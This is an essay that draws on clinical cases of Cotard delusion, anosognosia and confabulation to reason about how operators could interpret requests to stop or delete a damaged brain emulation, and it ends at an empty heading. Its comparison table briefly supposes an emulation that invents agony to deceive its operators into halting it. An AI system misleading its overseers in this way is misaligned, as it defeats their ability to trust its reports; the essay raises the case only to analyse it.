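# Cotard delusion, anosognosia and confabulation as models for stop requests from damaged brain emulations

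## Brain emulations, requests to stop and three neurological syndromes

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Suppose somebody does, from a scan the operators know was imperfect, and soon after they start it the emulation says, "I am dead, switch me off." This could be a plea from a person in a terrible state, the output of a broken part, or some of both, and what the operators ought to do depends on which it is.

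Neurologists and psychiatrists have seen patients with brain damage who sincerely say that they are dead (Cotard delusion), that a paralysed arm has just moved (anosognosia), or that they spent the morning at a job they left years ago (confabulation). These conditions are probably the closest available evidence on how a damaged emulation might talk. They bear on how anyone could tell a genuine request to stop from a statement produced by a fault, and on whether such a statement can still be a sign of real distress.

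A stop request here is any statement in which an emulation asks its operators to halt or delete it. Operators can restart an emulation they halted by mistake, but not one whose only copy they deleted. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher then at Oxford, pointed out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that operators could stop an emulation, delete it or restore it from a backup, so it might undergo "partial deaths" that seem less bad than ordinary death.

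### How far the field has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction between simulation and emulation from Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This contrast does not quite hold for damaged brains, because people who confabulate also make up memories. A faithful emulation of such a person ought to do the same, and for the same reasons as the original.

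Work on emulating the human brain has barely begun. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain, and researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Human-scale simulations have run on supercomputers, but as feasibility tests with much simplified neurons. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle whose investigator Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the report, said human emulation was "likely a few decades away" and estimated three to eight years for emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly.

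Stanford University is starting a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes the twin as an AI model that the team will train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Because non-invasive imaging does not resolve single neurons, the twin would be a simulation rather than an emulation by the definition above, however accurate its predictions.

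Most of the visible progress has been with the fruit fly. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a published brain model, with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, joined to a published physics model of the body. Only a handful of the neurons that run down from the brain link the two. They set such things as speed and turning, using mappings the team chose by hand, and separate controllers that had learned to imitate real flies move the legs. Learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

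The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that, two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington trained a model built on a nematode worm's wiring to make a fly's body walk. If a model with a worm's wiring can do this, a walking fly is weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and another co-author of the 2025 report, conceded that the company's model was not a full copy.

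*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, October 2026) answers part of that objection. The team built a network of 172,433 neurons from the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord, without training any of it, and connected it to a simulated body with two fixed rules. One rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and the other turned activity in the leg motor neurons into steps. The simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources spread over nine arenas. This fell to 18% when the team shuffled which neurons connect to which, while keeping the number and sign of each neuron's connections, and to 2% when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses off. The measured wiring therefore contributes to the behaviour here, which the worm-driven fly had put in doubt for Eon's demonstration.

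Only seven of the 15 known fly pathways the team tested met all the criteria it had set beforehand. A wiring diagram records how many synapses join two neurons, but it omits each synapse's exact strength and delay and the cells' electrical properties. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explained this in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), after a wave of fly-brain stunts on social media, and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies." Everything below about a human emulation that talks is therefore inference.

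These gaps are also the reason to expect early human emulations to be faulty. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, identify two sources of disorder in an emulation, the tendencies of the brain it copies and the flaws its builders introduce. They don't develop the second, but one candidate is missed synapses. Software that traces neurons overlooks some of them, and since synapses are thought to hold memories, Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, warn that the omissions could erase or distort what a person remembers. The October fly had a measurable fault. In a living fly, 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which encode smells, respond to a given odour. In the network as Minnick and colleagues first derived it from the wiring, a little input switched on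 67% of them, and they kept firing with no odour present. To get a realistic code, the team had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of the strength inferred from the wiring. In 2014, Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans of human brains might yield "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of."

### The three syndromes

Cotard delusion is the belief that one is dead, does not exist or has lost one's organs. *Cotard delusion, emotional experience and depersonalisation* (Davies and Coltheart, 2022) examines its typical form, "I am dead". The French neurologist Jules Cotard described a 43-year-old woman, Miss X, in 1880. According to the translation in the blog post *And then a Plank in Reason, broke,* (Neurocritic, 2022), she maintained that she had no brain, nerves, stomach or intestines, that she could not die a natural death, and that she would exist forever unless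 someone burned her. She had also tried to kill herself. Cotard's own patient therefore combined an impossible claim about herself with something that looks very much like a wish to stop. Doctors have since reported the delusion in psychotic depression, schizophrenia, encephalitis, stroke and epilepsy, among other conditions, so the words alone do not identify the underlying damage.

Anosognosia is a lack of awareness of one's own deficit, and the cases that matter most here involve paralysis after a stroke. Asked by a doctor to raise a paralysed left arm, a patient may say, "There, I've raised it," though the arm has not moved. *Inside the Phantom Limb* notes that anosognosia often occurs with a stranger condition, asomatognosia, in which some patients claim that the paralysed limb is not theirs. For emulations, anosognosia raises the opposite worry from Cotard delusion. An emulation with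 a comparable fault might report that all is well and never make a stop request it had good reason to make.

Confabulation is a sincere account of one's past or one's reasons, given without the memory or insight to support it. A man who has been on a hospital ward for weeks might answer a question about his morning with "I was at the office, we had a meeting." He isn't lying, and a visitor who didn't know his history could easily believe him. An emulation with gaps in its memory might likewise describe a past full of suffering that never happened, or give a reason for wanting to stop that is unrelated to what made it ask.

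### Four questions about one sentence

Whether a patient's claim is true, whether she means it and whether something is the matter with her are separate questions. It doesn't follow that nothing is the matter if she is plainly wrong, or that her claim is true if she plainly means it.

- Is the statement sincere? It is if the speaker has no intent to deceive. Statements typical of all three syndromes are sincere, and that is what makes the syndromes useful here: they show how much false speech can occur without any lying.
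- Is it true? This is the ordinary question of whether things are as the speaker says.
- Is it grounded? A grounded statement is one that the state it describes has caused in the normal way, as hunger causes "I'm hungry". A fault-generated statement comes mainly from a defect instead.
- Does it signal distress? It does if hearing it should make one think real distress more probable, whatever its literal content.

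The question about grounding is the least familiar, and the fly network illustrates it crudely. In a healthy fly, activity in the Kenyon cells is evidence of an odour. In the faulty network, a loop in the wiring produces the same activity, so even if an odour were present in the arena, the activity would match it only by coincidence.

A grounded statement is always true, or nearly so, because a state has to exist before it can cause anything. But a true statement is not necessarily grounded. Some statements are neither grounded nor fault-generated, such as lies and the honest mistakes of healthy speakers.

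Miss X's statement "I have no stomach" was false, but the same words could well be true from an emulation, since the 2008 roadmap, as Krzanowski and Krzanowski summarise it, does not require an emulation to have a full body. The table compares her with three imagined emulations and the stroke patient described above.

| Speaker and statement | Sincere? | True? | Grounded? | Signals distress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
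| Miss X: "I have no stomach" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bodiless emulation that knows how it was built: "I have no stomach" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Bodiless emulation with a Cotard-like fault: "I have no stomach" | Yes | Yes | No | Probably, if the human pattern carries over |
| Stroke patient with anosognosia: "There, I've raised it" | Yes | No | No | Not on its face |
| Emulation that invents a pain so that its operators will stop it: "I'm in agony" | No | No | No | Quite possibly |

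Miss X and the emulation with the Cotard-like fault make the same claim because of the same sort of defect, but only the emulation's claim is true. An operator who finds that a claim is correct has therefore not shown that the emulation is working properly. The claim "I am dead" could also be correct. Sandberg thinks scanning would most likely destroy the original brain, and if it does, the person who was scanned is dead in at least one sense. The emulation in the last row fakes agony in order to be stopped, but it presumably has some reason for wanting to stop, and ignoring that reason may be a mistake.

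The request "Switch me off" needs slightly different handling because it expresses a wish and is neither true nor false. One can still ask whether the emulation has that wish, and whether the wish or a defect in speech production caused the words. In a harder case, the emulation may very much want to stop because it believes that it is dead. Its wish would then be real but result from a fault, so asking whether the request is "genuine" does not settle much. Most of the disagreement is about cases of this kind.

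### Separate literatures and four views

No published work appears to apply all three syndromes to stop requests from emulations, so the comparison has to draw on literatures that developed separately. Clinicians wrote about living patients. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethics and consciousness out of their survey. Krzanowski and Krzanowski argue that emulations would inherit the human propensity for mental disorder, but they treat this as a problem in the philosophy of technology and set psychiatry aside. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski has examined the ethical problems that emulations' vulnerability would raise.

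The closest related work is perhaps *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper on what AI systems say about their inner states. It uses clinical cases in which people deny experiences they do have, and concludes that an AI system's denial cannot simply count as proof that it has no experiences. But the paper deals with denials, and a stop request is usually a claim that something is badly wrong. Sandberg suggested building a human emulation and asking it whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answers would be informative if they were grounded, but one could not assume that about a damaged emulation.

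The operators could take four views of the request "I am dead, switch me off." The first, best supported by confabulation, is that the sentence is only a symptom and carries no information about what the emulation feels or wants. The second, based on Cotard delusion, is that the sentence may be a false description of something the emulation is really experiencing. The third, from the ethics of medical consent, is that a false belief does not by itself invalidate a request, so the operators have to find out whether the emulation can still make this particular decision. The fourth, suggested by anosognosia, is that a damaged speaker may know more than it says, so the operators should look for that knowledge in its behaviour.

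## Confabulation and the view that the statement is only a symptom

Suppose operators start an emulation, and nine days later it tells them it has been tortured for a thousand years and wants to stop. On the view that such a request is only a symptom, the operators learn only that something in the emulation is broken.

A statement is evidence of distress only if a distressed speaker is more likely to make it than a speaker who isn't distressed. If distress raised the chance that an emulation would talk of torture from 20% to 60%, hearing such talk would triple the odds that it was in distress. But if a fault makes the emulation talk of torture in 60% of runs, distressed or not, the ratio of the two chances is 1, and by Bayes' rule the odds of distress don't change. On the symptom view, this ratio is close to 1 for a damaged speaker, and the same goes for what the speaker seems to want.

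Confabulation supports this view by showing how detailed and persistent a sincere statement can be when nothing of the kind has happened.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient with poor memory caused by frontal lobe damage. Henry correctly says that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", though it has been 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says that he adopted them, which is also untrue. Bortolotti calls the answer about the marriage a primary confabulation and the adoption story, which defends it, a secondary one.

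Cross-examination is therefore a poor way to catch a confabulation. When it exposed Henry's contradiction, he resolved it with another invention. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, a 77-year-old woman who talked about journeys she had never made. When doctors asked about them, she gave a plausible explanation for the lack of photographs.

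Henry's confabulations are provoked, meaning that they come in reply to questions. Spontaneous confabulations need no question, but a doctor can rarely rule out having prompted one. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) therefore counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a confabulation at least once. Of the 16 people with severe amnesia they studied at a hospital in Bern, six had done so. One was a 58-year-old woman recovering from a brain haemorrhage, who got up in the morning, packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse. She explained that she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet. All her children were adults, and she regularly got upset when people told her so.

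The team measured provoked confabulation by having the patients learn a list of words and counting the words they recalled that weren't on it. Healthy people produce about one such word over the whole test. The woman with the suitcase produced none. A 42-year-old woman with a brain injury from a car accident produced 37, yet she never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief. Since each kind of confabulation can occur without the other, Schnider and colleagues concluded that they are separate disorders rather than mild and severe forms of the same one.

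This matters to anyone who would use behaviour as a check on words. The woman with the suitcase meant what she said, and her actions fitted her words, but both came from the same false belief, so her actions were not evidence that it was true. An emulation that asks to stop and also tries to shut itself down presumably means what it says too, but both the request and the attempt could come from a false belief.

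Listeners also can't rely on confabulations to sound odd. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, note that less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or implausible in studies that counted them. They compare two women's accounts of how their illnesses began. One described a sore throat so bad that she couldn't go to school and her mother called the doctor. The other described a strong headache and vomiting. The first woman was confabulating, but only someone who knew she was 67 could tell. Another of their patients, while waiting for his own brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to bring in a friend, and the radiologist suspected nothing.

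### Rival explanations

The most familiar explanation of confabulation is that people are filling gaps in their memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. The DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of the American psychiatric manual, assumed this. Schnider and colleagues tested it with 15 questions about real things and 15 about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premont?" Nobody has memories of the nonexistent things, so the proper reply to those questions is "I don't know."

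Healthy people answered 0.8 of the 15 fake questions on average, amnesic patients who did not confabulate spontaneously answered 1.1, and spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so it could have missed a real difference. One man's results are more informative than the averages. He answered none of the fake questions, even though he had produced 26 false words in the list test and had once walked into a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange that afternoon's deer hunt.

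Belli and colleagues got a similar result with the Confabulation Battery, a standard set of questions that includes 30 to which the right reply is "I don't know." The woman with the imaginary journeys answered all 30 of these correctly but confabulated on five other questions in the battery. However, *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient who confabulated more than usual on "don't know" questions about his own past. Gap-filling probably explains some confabulations, but many occur in people who don't generally fill gaps.

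Because confabulation is not only gap-filling, an emulation might say "I don't know" to a dozen questions and confabulate on the next. Operators therefore couldn't trust it just because it was willing to admit ignorance. An emulation that knew its memory was poor might still confabulate. Belli and colleagues' other patient, a former office worker in his late fifties, kept confabulating even though he was well aware that his memory was failing.

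The strategic retrieval hypothesis, developed by the psychologists Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa, instead attributes confabulation to faulty retrieval. To remember something specific, a person has to search memory and then check whether what comes up is what they were looking for. According to the hypothesis, damage to these steps lets wrong material through. Schnider and colleagues' results on provoked confabulation fit the part about searching. Patients who recalled more of the correct words after a delay also tended to produce more false ones (a correlation of 0.76), perhaps because a wider search brings up more of both. An interviewer who presses a damaged emulation for details might likewise get more true memories and more false ones, with nothing to distinguish them.

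Dalla Barba and La Corte think the problem goes beyond memory. They use "temporal consciousness" for a person's ability to remember their own past, orient themselves in the present and foresee their own future. It doesn't include knowledge of impersonal facts, such as who is president, which patients who confabulate mostly keep. When temporal consciousness is distorted, people mistake habits and repeated events for specific events. A retired man who used to shop at the market every Saturday might say that he went there yesterday. The distortion also affects what people expect to do next. One patient tried to leave his hospital room because, he said, a taxi was waiting to take him to buy clothes.

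They argue that a person can confabulate only if at least part of the hippocampus, a structure central to forming memories, still works. They cite a review of 79 cases in which none of the patients had hippocampal damage, and point out that people who lose both hippocampi have amnesia without confabulation. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, rejects this account and reports that some confabulating patients have had very extensive hippocampal damage.

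Schnider's explanation covers only the patients who act on their confabulations. He proposes that the brain checks whether each memory or thought that comes to mind belongs to the present, and he calls this check reality filtering. It depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that the check happens 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person has recognised what the memory is about. If the filter fails, an old memory feels current. One of his patients, a retired psychiatrist, kept walking out of her therapy sessions because she was convinced she had patients to see.

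The psychiatrist did not change her mind even though her patients were never there. Schnider connects this to extinction, animals' ability to stop responding to a signal once the reward that used to follow it no longer comes. His group asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Patients who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face.

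Reality filtering can also go wrong without any missing tissue. Healthy volunteers made more errors on a hard version of Schnider's filtering task after taking L-dopa, which the body turns into the signalling chemical dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. By analogy, an emulation with every neuron and synapse in place might still confabulate if its builders set one chemical parameter wrongly.

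### The two-run recognition task

Schnider and colleagues used the 1996 version of their test to tell whether someone had stored a memory but lost track of when it belonged.

1. The patient looks at a series of 120 pictures, each for two seconds. Eight pictures come up six times each, and the other 72 come up once.
2. At each picture, the patient says whether it has already appeared in this run. A "yes" to a repeat is a hit, and there can be at most 40 of those. A "yes" to a picture making its first appearance is a false positive.
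3. An hour later, the patient does a second run. The pictures are the same, but eight different ones now repeat. The examiner tells the patient to forget the earlier run and to report only repeats within this one.

A patient can do well in the first run by answering "yes" to whatever looks familiar. In the second run everything looks familiar, so the patient has to sense whether a picture belongs to the present run or to the one an hour ago. The test therefore measures how much the false positives increase, relative to hits. Researchers call the result the temporal context confusion (TCC) score:

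TCC = (false positives in run 2 ÷ hits in run 2) − (false positives in run 1 ÷ hits in run 1)

Here is the calculation for two imaginary patients.

| | Run 1: hits | Run 1: false positives | Run 2: hits | Run 2: false positives | TCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 36 | 3 | 32 | 16 | 16/32 − 3/36 = 0.42 |
| Patient B | 25 | 5 | 24 | 6 | 6/24 − 5/25 = 0.05 |

Patient A had more hits and fewer false positives than patient B in the first run, and so seems to have the better memory. But in the second run, A repeatedly mistook pictures from an hour earlier for pictures from the last few minutes. B remembered less and made roughly the same proportion of mistakes in both runs.

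In the real experiment, all five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy participant, though the groups were small. The other amnesic patients scored about the same as healthy people. In later work, patients who stopped confabulating also recovered on the task. The score was not significantly related to provoked confabulation, so it would not have picked out the woman with the 37 false words.

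Schnider lists other limits of the task. Patients with extremely severe amnesia may store too little in the first run for the second to confuse them. One patient became so suspicious of the second run that he denied having seen any of the pictures before, which hid his problem until the examiners told him that correct recognitions would count too. Anyone using the task on an emulation would have to account for strategies like his.

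These results support the symptom view in one respect. In these patients, the feeling that something is happening now, or is about to, depends on a filter, and when the filter breaks, the feeling is no longer evidence of anything current. If an emulation with such a fault described its present torment vividly, the vividness would not be further evidence that the torment was happening.

### Invented reasons

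People who ask for something usually give a reason, and there is good evidence that people invent reasons as well as memories. The best-known example comes from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes how experimenters showed a picture of a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech and the right hand, and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. When asked to point to related pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

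The experimenter asked him why. His left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so an accurate answer about the shovel would have been "I don't know." He began, "Oh, that's simple." *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* recounts his explanation that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken coop.

Healthy people can do something similar. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, people in what looked like a consumer survey chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings, and they tended to pick the one furthest to the right. When asked why, they mentioned qualities such as softness or colour, but never the position. Bortolotti points out that the rightmost pair might really have looked brighter to some people, in which case brightness was their reason, even though they were wrong about the stockings.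 Others, she adds, may have thought they were being asked to justify their choice rather than to say what caused it. She still thinks most of them probably confabulated.

In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces, asked which face they found more attractive, and then asked why. On three trials per person, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap the photographs, so that people were looking at the face they had turned down when they explained their choice. They pointed out the swap in only 13% of these trials, and in most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In a computerised replication with 32 people in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants reported 17% of the swaps straight away. But when the researchers asked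 afterwards about any problems with the task, the share of participants who had reported at least one swap rose from 37.5% to 75%.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, examined what the silent participants had noticed. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs, asked which was more beautiful, and swapped the choice in eight trials per person. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped, participants correctly identified 115 of the 138 they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at the unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Ten of the 41 had reported nothing during the trials, and most of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture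 in front of them anyway.

Those eight knew the picture was not their choice and were playing along, so they weren't confabulating in the sense that matters here. The effect was weaker when the team used black-and-white faces like those in the 2005 study, and participants later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps. People may also say less about a swap when an experimenter is performing a card trick in front of them than about an error on a screen. So some people probably do miss the swap, but 13% is a poor estimate of how many notice it.

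### Bad reasons for real choices

The split-brain patient's explanation was worthless, but he had picked the correct card with his left hand. He chose the shovel because his right hemisphere had seen snow. *Split-Brain* describes another patient, Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared where only his right hemisphere could see it. His comments on the drawing showed that he had no idea why he had made it. Both men did something that made sense, for a reason they could not report.

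An observer who hears the story about the chicken coop but doesn't know about the snow scene would be wrong to infer from the patient's weak explanation that he picked the shovel at random. His explanation is almost no evidence of why he chose it, so the symptom view is right to discount what he said. But the view is wrong to discount the choice itself, which is strong evidence that he saw something related to shovels. Similarly, an emulation that gives an absurd reason for wanting to stop may still be responding to something real.

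Bortolotti similarly argues that healthy people who confabulate a reason usually still know what they chose or what they think, and are ignorant only of how they came to choose or think it. Nobody in the stockings study was wrong about which pair they had picked. Choice blindness is the only experiment on invented reasons in which people seem to lose track of the choice itself, so the symptom view relies on it most heavily, but Grassi and colleagues have put that experiment in doubt.

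However, the experimenters knew that the shovel was an apt choice because they had shown the patient the snow. The operators of an emulation would not have that advantage. The stockings study also shows that the cause of a choice can be trivial, such as the position of an item on a table. A stop request with an invented reason might come from severe pain or from something that trivial, and knowing that the reason is bad does not help the operators tell which.

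A defect in speech production could also make the emulation ask to stop when it has no wish to. Confabulation doesn't support this version of the symptom view, though. The woman with the suitcase believed what she said and wanted to go home, so her condition had affected her beliefs and wishes as well as her words.

### Confabulations that are true

Older definitions require confabulations to be false. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues against this by comparing confabulation with hallucination. Someone might hallucinate a cat on the sofa while a cat happens to be sitting there. Likewise, psychologists have led adults to "remember" getting lost in a shopping mall as children. If one of these adults had got lost in a mall but kept no memory of it, the confabulation would be true. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, gives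 the example of a hypochondriac who seems to remember having had thyroid cancer. He has little or no evidence for this, but he did have the cancer, and no doctor ever found it.

Bernecker and Michaelian disagree about what makes such cases confabulation. Bernecker thinks it is the missing causal history, meaning that the apparent memory does not depend in the right way on anything the person experienced or believed at the time. This is close to the idea of an ungrounded statement. Michaelian thinks it depends on whether the process that produced the memory is reliable, and denies that remembering has to draw on stored information from the event. Suppose an emulation's scan missed every trace of a childhood holiday, and its otherwise healthy memory system reconstructs the holiday accurately from what it knows about the family. Michaelian could count that as remembering, but Bernecker could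 not, because nothing from the original experience was preserved.

On either account, a statement shown to be a confabulation may still be true, but it no longer gives the operators a reason to believe it, so they have to rely on whatever other evidence they have.

### The thousand years

The operators can check part of the torture claim by arithmetic. A thousand years is about 365,000 days, so to live through them in nine days, the emulation would have had to run about 40,000 times as fast as a living brain. If reliable logs show that it ran at normal speed throughout, its claim is false as an account of those nine days.

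An emulation's claim to have been tortured for a thousand years would also be an unusual confabulation. Schnider classes confabulations that defy all plausibility as "fantastic" and says they are rare and occur in severe confusion, dementia or psychosis. The research on misplaced habits applies better to an emulation that says it spent the morning at the office. If an emulation makes the torture claim, its operators should suspect a more general breakdown than a fault in the reality filter.

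A confabulated story may still have a source. Schnider reports that confabulating patients sometimes recall events they have only talked about as if they had lived through them, and suggests this happens because the unfiltered brain stores thoughts in the same form as experiences. An emulation with this fault might turn something it had read or imagined into a memory. Operators could even have given it the idea that it was in pain by repeatedly asking whether it was.

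The source could also be something bad that did happen. Belli and colleagues describe a former office worker who told his doctors that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could see her lover. He was also certain that his sister was stealing from his house. His wife filed for divorce shortly after his symptoms began, and his sister, who regularly came to do the housework, had probably been moving his things. The accusations seem to have been false, but a doctor who dismissed them as meaningless would have missed that his marriage was ending. The emulation's operators might look for a painful fault that lasted a few minutes and came back at every restart.

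Operators have another reason to check, because a confabulation can happen to be true. Suppose that on the third night a timing error made the emulation run enormously fast for several hours, with its pain circuits stuck on and its memory storage switched off, so that it remembered nothing of that night. If an unrelated memory fault later made it say it had been tortured for a thousand years, it would be roughly right by accident, like the man with the undetected cancer. Operators who stopped looking once they had found the later fault would never learn what had happened.

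The wish to stop may come from some present state that the emulation cannot describe, such as constant pain, and the torture may be the explanation it comes up with when someone asks why. The torture would then correspond to the chicken coop, and the operators should look for whatever corresponds to the snow. Or perhaps the false memory came first and led to the wish, as the woman's belief about her little boy made her want to go home. Going home would not have given her what she wanted, because there was no hungry child. Deleting the emulation to save it from torture that isn't happening looks like a similar mistake, unless living with the belief is painful enough to be a reason in itself to delete it.

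## Cotard delusion and the view that a false statement reports a real experience

On the second view, operators who hear "I am dead, switch me off" should take "I am dead" as a poor description of a real experience. A person with vertigo who insists that the room is spinning is wrong about the room, but a doctor can still learn a lot from the complaint. Cotard delusion provides the best evidence for this view, because several patients turned out to have physical or emotional problems that loosely matched what they said.

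### What Miss X asked for

Cotard's own patient, Miss X, asked for someone to end her life. *Del delirio hipocondríaco en una forma grave de la melancolía ansiosa*, the Spanish translation of Cotard's 1880 paper, reports that she constantly begged people to burn her skin and bones, which were all she believed she had left, and that she tried several times to burn herself. LITFL's medical reference page *Cotard syndrome* also records that she asked to be burned alive.

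Her delusion explains why she asked for fire, the only thing she thought could end her. But it doesn't seem to explain why she wanted to die. Her illness had already lasted at least two years, with constant anguish, when doctors admitted her to the clinic at Vanves in 1874, and they admitted her because she had repeatedly tried to kill herself. Only after that did she arrive at what she called the truth, that she had no organs and that God did not exist. So her wish to die was apparently older than this delusion, which gave the wish a new form. (She already believed that God had damned her, so an earlier delusion may have played a part.)

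An emulation might similarly ask for one particular kind of deletion because of a delusion, while its wish to stop had another cause. If the operators corrected the delusion, the emulation might ask for something different and still want to stop.

Cotard also reports that doctors could push pins deep into most of Miss X's skin without her showing any pain, although her sense of touch seemed intact. "I have no nerves" was false, but it was close to something true about her. Cotard noticed that patients with ordinary anxious melancholia, an agitated form of depression, complain that their heads feel empty and that they no longer love anything, while his own patients said that they had no brain or no soul. He proposed that his patients were interpreting the same unhealthy sensations in a delusional way. Some patients with these delusions also wanted to die. One man said that his head was like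 an empty nut and begged people to kill him. A woman in another doctor's records believed that she had no blood and would live forever, and she begged people to cut her to pieces.

Miss X's later history is harder to reconcile with the second view. In the months before Cotard wrote, her anxiety eased considerably, and she laughed, joked and mocked people. Yet she made the same claims about her body as firmly as ever. If those claims had been a report of her anguish, they should have faded with it. They may have been a report of the numbness instead, or a belief that starts as an account of an experience may outlast it. Either way, if an emulation repeated the same sentence every day, its operators could not assume that the state behind it had stayed the same.

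Miss X never claimed to be dead. Mind Hacks' *An earlier illusory death* (2014) notes that Cotard's name only later came to mean "the delusion that you're dead", though the blog's author may have found a description of that delusion from 1576. Patients often make both kinds of claim, about their bodies and about their own existence. *Cotard's Syndrome in a Patient with Schizophrenia* (Huarcaya-Victoria, Ledesma-Gastañadui and Huete-Cordova, 2016) cites a review by the psychiatrists German Berrios and Rogelio Luque of 100 cases reported between 1880 and 1995. In that review, 86% of patients denied something about their bodies and 69% denied something about their own existence.

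### One factor or two

Most modern theorists keep Cotard's idea that the patient is interpreting a strange experience. They disagree about whether the experience alone is enough to produce the delusion.

On the one-factor account, which the American psychologist Brendan Maher developed in the 1970s, it is enough, because people with delusions reason normally about abnormal experiences. The philosopher Philip Gerrans applied this to Cotard delusion. Gerrans (2000), in *Refining the Explanation of Cotard’s Delusion*, discusses it alongside the related Capgras delusion, and his explanation, as Huarcaya-Victoria and colleagues summarise it, goes roughly like this:

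1. In a healthy person, sights, sounds and touches set off emotional responses, many of them too slight to notice.
2. Illness cuts the senses off from the limbic system, a group of brain regions involved in emotion. Nothing the person perceives now produces a response.
3. The person notices that nothing affects them any more, not even their own body, and looks for an explanation.
4. Being dead would explain it, so they conclude that they are dead.

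The second step is a 1998 proposal by the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran and the writer Sandra Blakeslee that Cotard patients have lost all emotional response to the world. In *Cotard delusion, emotional experience and depersonalisation*, Davies and Coltheart searched published cases of people who said "I am dead" for evidence for or against this. A total loss is hard to reconcile with the patients Cotard described, who moaned, talked without stopping and begged for help. A partial loss is more plausible. Someone can be terrified and still feel nothing on seeing their own children, and Cotard's melancholic patients complained of having no feelings while in obvious anguish.

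Two-factor theorists accept that a strange experience suggests the idea but think that a person with sound judgement would reject it. To use invented numbers, suppose a woman finds that nothing moves her, and that this is 1,000 times as likely if she is dead as if she is merely ill. If she would previously have thought illness a billion times more likely than death, she should now still think it a million times more likely. She would also have plenty of other evidence, such as being able to talk to a doctor. On this theory, a second problem must therefore be stopping her from rejecting the idea.

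Bott, Keller and colleagues (2016), in *Cotard Delusion in the Context of Schizophrenia*, summarise the version of the two-factor theory associated with the psychologist Max Coltheart. The first factor differs between delusions and accounts for what the person believes. The second, a failure to evaluate beliefs properly, is the same in all delusions, and Coltheart and his colleagues attribute it to damage in the right frontal lobe. The evidence for that location is weak in Cotard delusion. Bott and colleagues note that most patients scanned for structural brain damage had no gross changes, though they could have had subtler damage.

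If one factor is enough to cause the delusion, an emulation that says "I am dead" may reason well about everything, including whether it wants to continue, and the operators need only find out what has happened to its feelings. If the delusion takes two factors, the operators should expect a second fault, which could affect other beliefs on which its request to stop depends.

### Why "I am dead" and not "you are an impostor"

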